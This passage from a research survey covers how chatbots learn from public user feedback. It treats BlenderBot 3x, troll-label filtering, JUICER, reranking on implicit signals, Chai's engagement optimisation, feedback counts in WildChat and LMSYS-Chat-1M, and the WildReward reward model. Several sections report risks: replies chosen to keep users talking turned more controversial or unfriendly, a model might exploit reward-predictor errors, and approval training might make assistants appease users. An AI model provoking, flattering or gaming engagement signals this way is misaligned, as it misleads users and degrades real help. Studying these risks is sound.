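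Xu and colleagues estimated that around 30% of users were adversarial or toxic. They counted a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, so one flagged message was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20. About 26% of conversations met that threshold, and 47% met a threshold of 1%. Hostile conversations were much rarer in a small test before the launch, which recruited users through advertisements. After the launch, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive.

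Paid crowdworkers rated about 13,000 of the messages, with three voting on each. They judged 83.1% of the bot's messages good but only 66.3% of the users', and only 45.5% of the users' in adversarial conversations. The users' low ratings are a problem for the self-feeding chatbot's method of imitating satisfied users, at least without a filter.

The crowdworkers also rated messages that users had already given a thumbs up or thumbs down, which helps show how reliable the users' ratings were.

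| User's reaction to the bot's message | Share that crowdworkers rated good |
| --- | --- |
| Liked | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 82.5% |
| Disliked, "other" reason | 70.5% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Disliked as off topic | 38.4% |

A like adds little, because the raters also approved of most messages that drew no reaction. A dislike is more informative, but by the raters' standard, more than half of the messages flagged "nonsensical" were not bad. The raters may also be wrong, since an outsider may accept a fluent reply that missed the point. Xu and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that conversation is hard to judge.

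### Users who give false ratings

Users can rate a chatbot honestly or dishonestly regardless of how politely they chat with it. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied dishonest ratings in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They built a test in which simulated users supply messages labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and a classifier learns from those labels to recognize unsafe language. Half the users are "helpers", who label correctly, and the rest are "trolls" of various kinds. Ordinary trolls reverse 80% of their labels, lazy ones often label at random, and "gaslight" trolls submit only subtly offensive messages and label them all safe.

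The defences rely on cross-validation. The developer splits the labeled messages into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one part, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. A user's label is suspect if it disagrees with the prediction. The developer can then delete the suspect examples, delete every example from users whose labels are suspect too often, or delete every example from the worst users and only the suspect ones from the rest. The table shows the final classifier's error rate on clean data.

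| Training data | Helpers only | With ordinary trolls | With lazy trolls | With gaslight trolls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Suspect examples removed | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Suspect users removed | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Both methods combined | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| All false labels removed by someone who knows them | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Trolls tend to mislabel messages repeatedly, so a user's record helps to identify false labels. Removing whole users is too blunt on its own because most simulated trolls also supply some correct labels. Against gaslight trolls, all three filters did more harm than good. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the data contained no correctly labeled examples of such messages. The classifier had learned from the trolls that subtle insults are safe, so it had no basis for flagging those labels as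 false.

In a test on 527 real messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3, a user-based filter found poor-quality messages more accurately when it considered the sender's other messages. This supports the idea that bad behavior clusters by user, but the test did not check whether the filter could spot dishonest ratings.

False ratings seem to have been a smaller problem in the real deployment than in the simulation. When Xu and colleagues removed the feedback of users who often disagreed with a classifier trained on other people's thumbs ratings, the resulting model's accuracy rose only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Many hostile users apparently still gave honest feedback. In adversarial conversations, the raters approved of 80.9% of liked messages, compared with 76.6% of messages without a reaction and only 35.6% of those flagged as off topic.

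### How BlenderBot 3x was trained

Xu and colleagues used the public's thumbs together with the crowdworkers' ratings, in four steps:

1. **Train a reward model.** A classifier learns from 94,428 thumbs and 22,928 crowd ratings to predict whether people would call a message good or bad. They also added existing collections of safe and unsafe messages.
2. **Label the log.** The reward model labels the bot's messages in the log as good or bad, including the great majority that no user had rated.
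3. **Train the chatbot.** It learns to imitate the good messages by ordinary next-token prediction. For the bad ones, it learns to make them less probable, using the Cringe loss.
4. **Repeat.** The improved chatbot writes new messages, the reward model labels them, and the chatbot trains on those too.

The Cringe loss, which Adolphs and colleagues had introduced in 2022, works token by token. For each token of a bad message, it picks a rival token from those that the model itself considers most likely at that point. It then compares the two:

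$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{\text{rival}}}}{e^{s_{\text{rival}}} + e^{s_{\text{bad}}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{bad}}$ and $s_{\text{rival}}$ are the scores that the model gives the two tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Training reduces the loss by raising the rival's score above the bad token's. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the rival is 2 points ahead, it falls to 0.13. Suppose a user asks the bot for its favorite fruit and it answers "I like Tuesday". The rival to "Tuesday" might be "mangoes", and training would favor it. But the label applies to the whole message, so the loss also penalizes "I" and "like", which were fine. Also, nobody checks that the rival is a good choice. Like KTO, though, the Cringe loss needs no preference pairs.

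The reward model learned more from crowdworkers than from the public. Its accuracy was 80.7% when trained on the public's thumbs feedback alone, 88.8% with crowd ratings alone and 89.2% with both, after unreliable users were removed. Training on fewer than 2,000 crowd ratings gave higher accuracy than training on all the public's feedback. However, the test favored the crowd ratings because it measured agreement with crowdworkers.

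To test which parts of the method mattered, Xu and colleagues trained versions of a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model and had the reward model grade their replies. The original model's replies passed 83.3% of the time, compared with 79.0% after training to imitate everything users had written and 85.1% after training directly on users' thumbs ratings. Training a reward model on those same ratings and using it to label the whole log gave 89.5%. The full reward model gave 90.4%, and a second round gave 94.5%. The ratings were therefore much more useful when a classifier trained on them labeled the unrated messages and smoothed out some of the rating errors.

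These grades partly measure whether the chatbot learned to match its teacher's preferences. A separate measure, overlap in wording with expert-written replies, rose less, from 16.5 to 17.8 out of 100.

In the final test of the 175-billion-parameter model, crowdworkers judged its replies at points in 213 real conversations that had been kept out of the reward model's training. They rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The rate rose with each of the three rounds of training, from 88.7% to 90.9% to 94.4%. Some of the gain may come from hand-written rules that Xu and colleagues added in the second round, after analyzing errors, to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation that the reward model had failed to detect.

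Xu and colleagues also put the new model on the public website. Over 957 conversations, users liked 3.47% of its messages, up from 2.12% for the old model, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%. They flagged fewer messages as off topic but slightly more as nonsensical or repetitive, whereas the crowdworkers had found fewer nonsensical replies from the new model. Users clicked so rarely that these differences in flagging reasons may be due to chance.

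The crowdworkers judged 213 conversations, all with a safe context. Training on the reward model's labels didn't make the small model safer in hostile conversations. In the most adversarial ones, the share of its replies that passed a safety classifier fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Adding unsafe replies as further bad examples often made it incoherent, probably because it learned what to avoid without learning what to say instead. Training it to name a sensitive subject, politely decline to discuss it and suggest another topic, while penalizing the same refusal in harmless conversations, raised the pass rate to 99.6%. The quality score stayed at 90.4%.

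This experiment shows that feedback from the public can improve a chatbot with help from paid raters. It is weaker evidence about implicit verbal feedback, because the thumbs ratings were explicit and the training didn't use what dissatisfied users wrote.

### Turning complaints into better replies

In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) used the written complaints to correct the chatbot's bad replies. In one example, the bot changes the subject and the user replies, "That's a quick topic change!", and asks to go back to fruit drinks. Their method, JUICER, uses a reply corrector, a model that reads the conversation, the bad reply and the complaint, and writes 60 possible replacements. A satisfaction classifier then picks the one it scores as most likely to be good, or discards the case if none scores well enough. They then train the chatbot on the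 chosen replacements.

Some complaints, such as "You are talking nonsense!", show that a reply failed but don't suggest a better one. To find more useful complaints, Shi and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each one was to the bot's next message, assuming that a bot that understood a complaint would respond to its content. About 62% of the cases passed this test.

JUICER was developed on conversations with crowdworkers, who rated and commented on every bot message. To imitate a real deployment, the researchers kept only a fifth of the ratings and corrections but all the written complaints. In new conversations, crowdworkers rated 33.2% of the replies from the starting model, the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 2, as good. Training on the workers' corrections raised this to 39.4%, and JUICER raised it to 41.9%. Adding DIRECTOR to JUICER raised it to 45.5%. DIRECTOR gives the model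 a second output for judging whether each next word belongs in a good reply. The overall rating of the conversation improved only with DIRECTOR, from 3.09 to 3.34 out of 5.

Shi and colleagues also tried the self-feeding chatbot's approach of training the model to predict the complaints. With a fifth of the data, this made its replies less like the workers' corrections than they were before any training. But Shuster and colleagues report that in a related experiment with the full data, training on complaints raised the share of good replies from 33.2% to 37.0%. Predicting a complaint may therefore help a little, but rewriting the reply that caused it looks more promising.

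Recognizing complaints from ordinary users is the bigger obstacle. On the crowdworkers' conversations, the satisfaction classifier told good replies from bad with about 75% accuracy using the reply and its context, and about 95% when it also had the next message. On 923 replies from the real BlenderBot 3 deployment, it scored 56.6% without the next message and 59.7% with it, where guessing would score 50%. The crowdworkers were told to explain every fault, whereas members of the public may ignore one or change the subject. Shi and colleagues had not trained the classifier on real users, which would probably help, but the drop shows how far results from paid conversations can overstate the value of follow-up messages.

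### Learning from ordinary replies

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) labeled 3.1 million bot messages from the released BlenderBot conversations as good or bad based on what the user did next, without using the thumbs ratings. Their alternative criteria for a good message included any reply from the user, a reply of at least 20 words, and a joyful reply of at least 5 words. They used existing classifiers to detect sentiment and joy. The minimum length excluded very short replies, which those classifiers handled badly and which may also show a lack of interest.

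For each signal, Pang and colleagues trained a model to predict the label from the conversation so far and the bot's message, without seeing the user's reply. A 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot, which they did not retrain, then wrote 20 possible replies, and the predictor chose the one with the highest score, a method called reranking. Five crowdworkers compared each chosen reply with the ordinary model's reply, and GPT-3.5 checked the replies for unwanted behavior. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost.

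| Reply chosen for | Lead in points | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (the ordinary model) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Highest probability under the chatbot itself | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| User writes 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| User writes 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
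| 5 words or more, sentiment not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 words or more, positive sentiment | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| 5 words or more, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Choosing replies to keep the user talking did not increase preference for the chatbot, and the share of controversial replies rose from 17.0% to 24.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chosen replies may provoke the user into answering. Choosing replies likely to draw long, joyful answers gave a 9.5-point lead in preference and halved the controversial replies. Choosing only for long answers gave the biggest lead, 12 points, but also made the chatbot unfriendly more often, perhaps because angry users also write a lot.

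Only the leads for 20 words and for joy were statistically significant at the 5% level. The behavior figures come from 200 replies each, so the rise in controversial replies amounts to 15 replies and could partly be chance. The crowdworkers judged single replies, so it is unclear whether real users would have talked longer or enjoyed themselves more.

The predictors were weak. On test sets with equal numbers of good and bad messages, they were right between 60% and 76% of the time. Pang and colleagues dropped the prediction of how many more messages the user would send because its accuracy stayed below 60%. For "user replies", the predictor already gave the ordinary model's replies an average score of 0.957 out of 1. This left little room to tell good replies from bad ones, which may explain the near tie.

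Even a weak predictor can help when it only has to choose among 20 replies to the same message, as See and Manning also found. Pang and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning on the same signals would need safeguards to keep the model from exploiting the predictor's errors.

They also acknowledge that fewer controversial replies could mean fewer conversations about injustice or a bad day. In casual chat, putting the user in a good mood is close to the chatbot's purpose. When the tenant asks about a notice period, mood is a much poorer guide to whether the reply was good. Whether training on approval makes assistants appease their users is a separate question.

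GPT-3.5 also compared the replies, but its choices matched the researchers' only 64.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the crowdworkers. Its average judgments over many replies still favored roughly the same signals. Similar problems with LLM judges complicate later experiments.

### When engagement is the goal

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used some of the same signals, but their goal was to maximize engagement. They worked on Chai, an app whose users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Their chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, further trained on novels because ordinary conversation data made it bland.

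They tried three ways of labeling the bot's messages. The first marked the last few messages of each conversation as unengaging and all the earlier ones as engaging. In the simplest version of this method, a message is bad only if the user never replies to it, so the final message is labeled bad even if the user left to catch a train. The second marked a message as bad if the user pressed the button to regenerate it. The third used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of messages.

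A reward model learned to predict these labels. For each user message, the chatbot generated several replies (four in the early tests) and sent the one the reward model scored highest. Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without the reward model and compared conversation length. For the most promising versions, they also tracked at least 10,000 new users in each group for 30 days to see how many came back.

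Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. More training data helped a great deal, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A small reward model trained on 24 million examples lengthened conversations by about 50%, although part of that gain came from showing it more of the conversation.

These results are stronger than Pang and colleagues' in one respect, because real users decided whether to stay. They don't contradict the finding that "user replies" brought no gain in preference, since people can keep answering a chatbot whose individual replies an outsider wouldn't choose. Coming back days later is better evidence of enjoyment than a long conversation, but people can also come back out of habit. For an assistant, a longer conversation could mean worse help. The tenant who needed three attempts to get a one-paragraph summary sent more messages than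 someone who got it on the first try, and Chai's length label would count both failed summaries as engaging.

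## How much feedback do public chat logs contain?

Meta and Chai studied reactions to their own chatbots. Most academic researchers don't run a popular chatbot, so they work with published logs, mainly WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Four teams have counted the feedback in these logs. Their results range from 18% to 92% of follow-up messages, largely because the teams counted different things in different kinds of conversation.

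### Where the conversations came from

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave the public free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in exchange for their conversations. People could use both chatbots without an account on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations of machine learning models. Users first agreed to let the team collect, use and share their data, then confirmed that the team might publish it. Between April 2023 and May 2024, people at about 205,000 internet addresses held just over a million conversations, 76% of them with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the rest with GPT-4. About 22% of the addresses were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China. Zhao and colleagues warn that many users probably had a connection to IT, given where the chatbots were hosted, and that links on Reddit may have brought in members of particular forums.

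*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations held from April to August 2023 on a website for comparing models. Visitors could talk to one model, to two anonymous models side by side, or to two models of their choice. The site was free and needed no registration, and visitors agreed to the release of their conversations by accepting its terms of use. It offered 25 models, but the default, an open model called Vicuna-13B, answered in 49% of the conversations and GPT-4 in fewer than 1%.

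Many of these visitors wanted to test the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models. Someone who poses a riddle to test a model may move on after a wrong answer, because the test is over. In the side-by-side modes, a complaint may also have been about the other model's answer. Liu and colleagues consider WildChat closer to what people need from a chatbot, with longer conversations and more complex tasks.

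Neither WildChat nor LMSYS-Chat-1M is a typical sample of requests. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing both, shows a cluster of WildChat conversations that generate prompts for the image generator Midjourney and a cluster of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations about chemistry. Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted some of the near-identical prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat also includes a scrambled version of each user's internet address, which helps researchers link conversations that may come from the same person. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), LMSYS-Chat-1M offers only limited information of this kind.

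People can also donate their chats to the ShareLM collection, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues built along with a plugin for contributing conversations. These volunteers may differ from people who accept terms of use to get a free chatbot. None of the four teams used ShareLM for their counts.

About 41% of WildChat conversations and a third of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M have more than one user message. The rest can't contain any feedback, because the user never replied to the chatbot.

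### Four counts

Don-Yehiya and colleagues read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and looked for five kinds of feedback in the remaining 223. They then had Mixtral, an open language model, search every multi-turn conversation in the log for the same five kinds. Liu and colleagues also used these five kinds, but labeled every follow-up message by hand in 109 conversations, one of which they later dropped.

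The other two teams used language models to label messages from WildChat. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort follow-up messages into new requests, praise, and re-attempts at the same task with or without feedback. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to label a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from a later and larger edition of WildChat as negative, neutral or positive.

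| Count | Log | Counted out of | What counts as feedback | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by hand | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 223 multi-turn conversations | Any of the five kinds | 77 conversations (34.5%), with 101 cases |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by Mixtral | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 334,319 multi-turn conversations | Any of the five kinds | 115,312 conversations (34.5%), with 173,859 cases |
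| Liu and colleagues, by hand | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 148 follow-ups in 74 conversations already known to contain feedback | Any of the five kinds | 106 follow-ups (72%) |
| Liu and colleagues, by hand | WildChat | 179 follow-ups in 34 conversations | Any of the five kinds | 165 follow-ups (92%) |
| Jin and colleagues, by GPT-4o | WildChat | All user messages, including opening requests | Another attempt at the same task, or praise | 26.5% re-attempts with feedback, 4.8% without, 1.25% praise |
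| Peng and colleagues, by gpt-oss-120b | WildChat, later edition | 10,000 follow-ups | Clear criticism or approval only | 17% negative, 1% positive, 82% neutral |

Some of the differences disappear when the percentages use the same denominator. Opening requests, which can't be feedback, make up 27% of the messages that Jin and colleagues counted. Of the remaining messages, 36% are re-attempts with feedback, 6.5% are re-attempts without it and 1.7% are praise. Together, these make up about 45% of follow-ups, compared with 18% for Peng and colleagues.

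Much of the remaining gap comes from the instructions given to the models. Peng and colleagues told their model to rely only on strong, explicit evidence, and to label a follow-up question neutral unless it clearly showed approval or disapproval. Jin and colleagues told theirs to count any re-attempt that included explicit or implicit feedback "or a revised prompt". If the tenant in the lease example asks "Does the rent include heating?", Peng and colleagues would count the message as neutral, Jin and colleagues could count it as a re-attempt with feedback, and under the five kinds it could be a request for clarification. Peng and colleagues read 200 of the labeled messages and found that about 14% of the neutral ones were follow-up questions related to the previous answer. Counting those as feedback would raise their total from 18% to nearly 30%.

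Jin and colleagues also showed GPT-4o only the user's two requests, not the answer between them, so the model couldn't distinguish a new request that repaired a failure from one that built on a success. In one published example, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, and then how its different social classes see the custom. GPT-4o labeled the second request a re-attempt with feedback, but the user may simply have been curious. The instructions give "Can you make it more rhyme?" as an example of a re-attempt with feedback, whereas Shaikh and colleagues would probably count such a request as a sign of success. The 26.5% is better read as the share of messages that continue a task with some new information than as the share that express dissatisfaction.

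Peng and colleagues' count may instead be too low. Before sampling, they removed requests of fewer than five words. If they also applied this filter to follow-ups, it would have removed messages such as "Thank you" and "That's wrong". The later edition of WildChat also has large, unexplained jumps in daily traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the activity that doesn't look like conversation. Any automated messages would probably count as neutral, so they could make feedback look rarer than it is among people.

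The very high shares that Liu and colleagues found depend on which conversations they labeled. Their LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations came from the 77 in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so a high share was guaranteed. Their WildChat conversations averaged about six user messages, compared with 2.5 in the whole log, and feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on. In the LMSYS-Chat-1M sample, 58% of second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onward. In the WildChat sample, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward contained feedback. Jin and colleagues found that re-attempts with feedback made up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn.

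One explanation is that people who get what they want tend to leave, so those still writing after five turns are mostly still working on the same problem. Long conversations are therefore rich in feedback, but only 3.7% of WildChat conversations have more than ten turns. A developer who selects long conversations will get many complaints per message, mostly from people whose tasks went badly or needed many revisions.

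All four teams found that praise is rare. Don-Yehiya and colleagues hand-labeled 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 31 error reports and only 9 cases of praise. Mixtral's labels included about 15 negative cases for every positive one. Jin and colleagues suggest that satisfied users often just end the conversation.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also argue that feedback becomes more common as chatbots improve, but their comparison is too loose to show that better models cause more feedback. An earlier study found 11 cases of negative feedback in 100 conversations with the 2019 self-feeding chatbot, while their own sample contained about 41 per 100. The older conversations included 48 errors, so users had plenty to complain about. But those users were paid workers, and the bot's requests for corrections may have replaced some of their complaints.

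### How reliable the labels are

People don't fully agree on what counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues had two team members label about 54 of the same conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which kind it was. The first figure is close to the 0.65 that Don-Yehiya and colleagues reported. Only 5 of 443 messages fitted more than one kind, so the disagreement is mostly about the boundaries between kinds.

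Language models make many more mistakes. In the 223 conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had annotated by hand, Mixtral marked 134 passages as feedback. Only 58 of these matched the 101 cases found by human annotators, and Mixtral identified the right kind of feedback in only 38 of the 58. It never used the label for users who point out an error without correcting it. Some of its false alarms are debatable. One user asked a chatbot how it worked and then wrote "Can I make you on my own computer?", which Mixtral labeled a request for clarification and the human annotator treated as a new request. Asking Mixtral to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 didn't help filter out mistakes, because it gave a 5 to over 96% of its findings.

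These errors partly cancel out in the totals. Mixtral found feedback in 34.5% of conversations across the log, the same share that the human annotator found in the small sample. But if Mixtral's error rates held for the whole log, only about 75,000 of its 173,859 cases would match a human's judgment, and it would have missed more than 50,000 others. So the share of conversations may be about right even if more than half of the individual labels are wrong, which matters for training on them.

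Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with new instructions and worked examples. Given short excerpts that ended with a message containing feedback, it recognized the feedback in 69.2% of them. When it had to label every user message after the first in a whole conversation, it found only 35.9% of the messages with feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Its yes-or-no answers were right 41.6% of the time. Always answering "feedback" would have been right about 67% of the time, because feedback was so common in these conversations. Liu and colleagues used the human labels instead to analyze how feedback changes over a conversation.

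Automatic counts can therefore be too high or too low. Mixtral found a third more cases than the human annotator did. GPT-4o-mini would report about 40% fewer than the human labels contain, because it missed more messages than it flagged by mistake. No single correction applies to the other two counts, which used different models and instructions. Jin and colleagues report no check of GPT-4o's accuracy. Peng and colleagues read their 200 examples and describe the accuracy of their negative and positive labels as high, but give no figure. Based on these counts, perhaps a fifth to a half of follow-ups in WildChat react to the last answer in some way, depending on how broadly one defines a reaction.

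Liu and colleagues' results also contain an unexplained inconsistency. Their yes-or-no scores imply that about 67% of the labeled messages contained feedback, but their scores for sorting messages into positive, negative and neutral imply only about 25%. The 35.9% figure is therefore less certain than it looks, though GPT-4o-mini did poorly on both tasks.

The count of praise is especially sensitive to labeling errors because praise is rare. Jin and colleagues count 1.25% of messages as praise. If GPT-4o had mislabeled one in a hundred of the other follow-ups as praise, more than half of the messages counted as praise would be errors. The real error rate may be much lower, since words like "thanks" and "perfect" are easy to spot, and Mixtral never confused praise with complaints. But when Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Mixtral to look only for rephrasings and praise, just half of the passages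 it marked as praise were correct.

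## How do user reactions become a reward?

Developers usually convert a reaction into a good-or-bad label or a score and use that as the reward. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained models on Mixtral's labels for LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the models improved even though the labels contained many errors. Later methods grade reactions on a finer scale, let a model learn from its own users, or replace the user's reaction with a predicted one.

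### Training on praise

Don-Yehiya and colleagues first fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 8,448 answers that users had praised. For each model, an annotator compared 100 pairs of answers, one from before training and one from after, without knowing which was which. The trained models won 69%, 81.5% and 77% of the comparisons, respectively.

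These wins are weaker evidence than they look, because none of the three models had already learned to chat, and almost any chat data teaches a pretrained model to answer questions. The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of randomly chosen answers from the log. With GPT-4 as judge, this model beat the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised answers. The gap was 4 points with one automatic reward model as judge and 6 points with another. Training on praised answers therefore helped slightly more than training on random ones. The human annotator didn't compare the two.

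The automatic graders were unreliable. One rated the trained 1.4-billion-parameter model better in only 31% of comparisons, while the human annotator preferred it in 69%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that the graders had learned only from the output of stronger models.

To use complaints as well, they continued training the largest model with KTO. They kept only the messages that pointed out an error, because these were the clearest complaints, and discarded many of them to balance the complaints with the praise. According to the automatic judges, this raised the model's win rate against the untrained version by another 1 to 4 points.

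### WildReward: grading reactions on a scale

Training directly on labeled answers uses only the answers in the log. A reward model can also score new answers that no user has seen. Peng and colleagues trained such a model, WildReward, on English and Chinese conversations from WildChat. To label the conversations, they showed gpt-oss-120b each request, the answer and the user's next message, and had it rate the user's satisfaction on a five-level scale.

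| Level | Example of a next message | Training label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit rejection | "No, that's not what I need." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "Okay, next question." | None |
| Positive engagement | "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

Because clear praise is rare, Peng and colleagues searched the neutral messages for approval they might have missed. They relabeled a neutral message as positive if it was close in meaning to an approving message within two turns of it. They reasoned that a user who is pleased with the answers on a topic was probably pleased with the ones in between. This added about 12,310 positive examples, and 18 of the 20 cases they read supported the idea. Without these examples, the smaller version of WildReward was two points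 less accurate on both the chat and the math questions of one benchmark.

WildReward overruled 572 complaints about justified refusals and dropped the remaining neutral cases, which left about 186,000 examples. Dropping the neutral cases avoids treating silence as dislike, but WildReward therefore learns nothing from users who were satisfied and didn't say so. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* instead tries to estimate preferences over all answers, including those without a reaction.

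Some of WildReward's labels come from an LLM's judgment of the answer, not from the user's reaction. Peng and colleagues instructed gpt-oss-120b to judge by the user's message alone unless the message was unclear. In that case, it could check the answer itself and label the message as positive engagement if the answer was good or as a rejection if it was poor. Peng and colleagues don't report how many labels were assigned this way, or how well a reward model would do if it learned only from gpt-oss-120b's judgments of the answers.

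The exception may also help explain why the data contains so much approval. Only about one in 18 clear reactions in the first sample of follow-up messages was positive, but the reported figures imply that positive examples make up nearly 30% of the final dataset. The broader definition of approval and the recovered cases also contribute to the increase.

### Turning four levels into a score

WildReward learns from these labels through ordinal regression, a method for categories that have an order. For each answer, the model estimates three probabilities: that the label $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training minimizes

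$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P(y>k) + \big(1-\mathbb{1}(y>k)\big)\log\big(1-P(y>k)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}(y>k)$ is 1 if the label is above $k$ and 0 otherwise. To score a new answer, the model adds up the probabilities:

$$R = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y>k)$$

Suppose WildReward gives one of the bulleted summaries from the lease example probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 of having a label above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6. This is the expected label, since the probabilities imply a 10% chance of a 1, 30% of a 2, 50% of a 3 and 10% of a 4.

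If the tenant then writes "I said one paragraph", the label is 2. This is above 1 but not above 2 or 3, so the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.4 − log 0.9, or about 1.13. Most of the loss comes from the middle term, because the model had predicted a 60% chance of a label above 2. Training lowers that probability, and the score of similar answers falls. The method doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 matters as much as the step from 3 to 4, although the final score does count each step as one point.

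An ordinary reward model learns only which of two answers to the same request is better, so its scores for different requests may not be comparable. WildReward is trained on labels that use one scale for all requests. On 948 answers from conversations it had not trained on, it was better than models trained on pairs at separating answers that drew approval from answers that drew complaints. The test favored WildReward because the test labels came from the same method as its training labels. Two of the researchers had also removed complaints that they thought reflected personal taste.

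### How well WildReward does

Peng and colleagues built WildReward on two sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, and compared it with eight reward models trained on preference pairs. The table shows results, in percent, for the version with 8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | WildReward-8B | Best of the eight others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench Easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
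| RM-Bench Normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correct answers | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward beat all eight on two of the seven tests, but its lead was large only on RM-Bench Hard, where two 70-billion-parameter reward models scored 47.8 and 54.0. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors and ignores differences in style. Of the nearly 40 reward models it evaluated, even the best struggled to beat random guessing when the style favored the wrong answer. Peng and colleagues attribute WildReward's result to users complaining about long answers that are wrong, while other reward models may learn to favor length.

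The base model may explain part of the lead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which Peng and colleagues left out of their comparison, describes reward models trained on preference pairs. Its 8-billion-parameter version, built on Qwen3, scored 91.9, 85.7 and 70.1 on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench. It matched WildReward on the hard part and was well ahead on the others. User reactions can train a strong reward model without paid preference data, but these scores don't show that they teach it anything preference pairs can't.

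Peng and colleagues compared pairs of training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many distinct users as the other. The set with more users produced the better reward model at every size they tried. They attribute this to the diversity of the users, but the larger group probably also made more varied requests, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The WildReward paper tests whether its reward model can improve a chatbot by using it to train Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 requests. The chatbot wrote several answers to each request, WildReward scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO. When the chatbot wrote all its answers before training began, its average over six benchmarks rose only from 58.1 to 58.6. When it wrote new answers throughout training, so that the pairs reflected its current behavior, the average rose to 62.6. The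 same procedure with ArmoRM, an older reward model trained on about a million pairs, reached 60.4.

Scores rose most on two benchmarks where GPT-4o mini judges the answers, from 33.1 to 41.3 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 55.7 to 63.5 on Arena Hard. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems with known solutions, also rose from 83.6% to 87.9%, so the improvement doesn't depend only on GPT-4o mini's judgments.

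### Learning from one's own users

The answers in public logs came from other chatbots, many of them stronger than the models that researchers train on those answers. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) studied whether a model could improve from reactions to its own behavior, with no stronger model involved. In its experiments, a person and a model play a game in which both see ten tangrams, abstract shapes that people describe in very different ways. The person knows which three to five shapes are the targets and describes them, often over several messages. The model selects or deselects shapes, and the players fail if it hasn't found exactly the right set within 20 turns.

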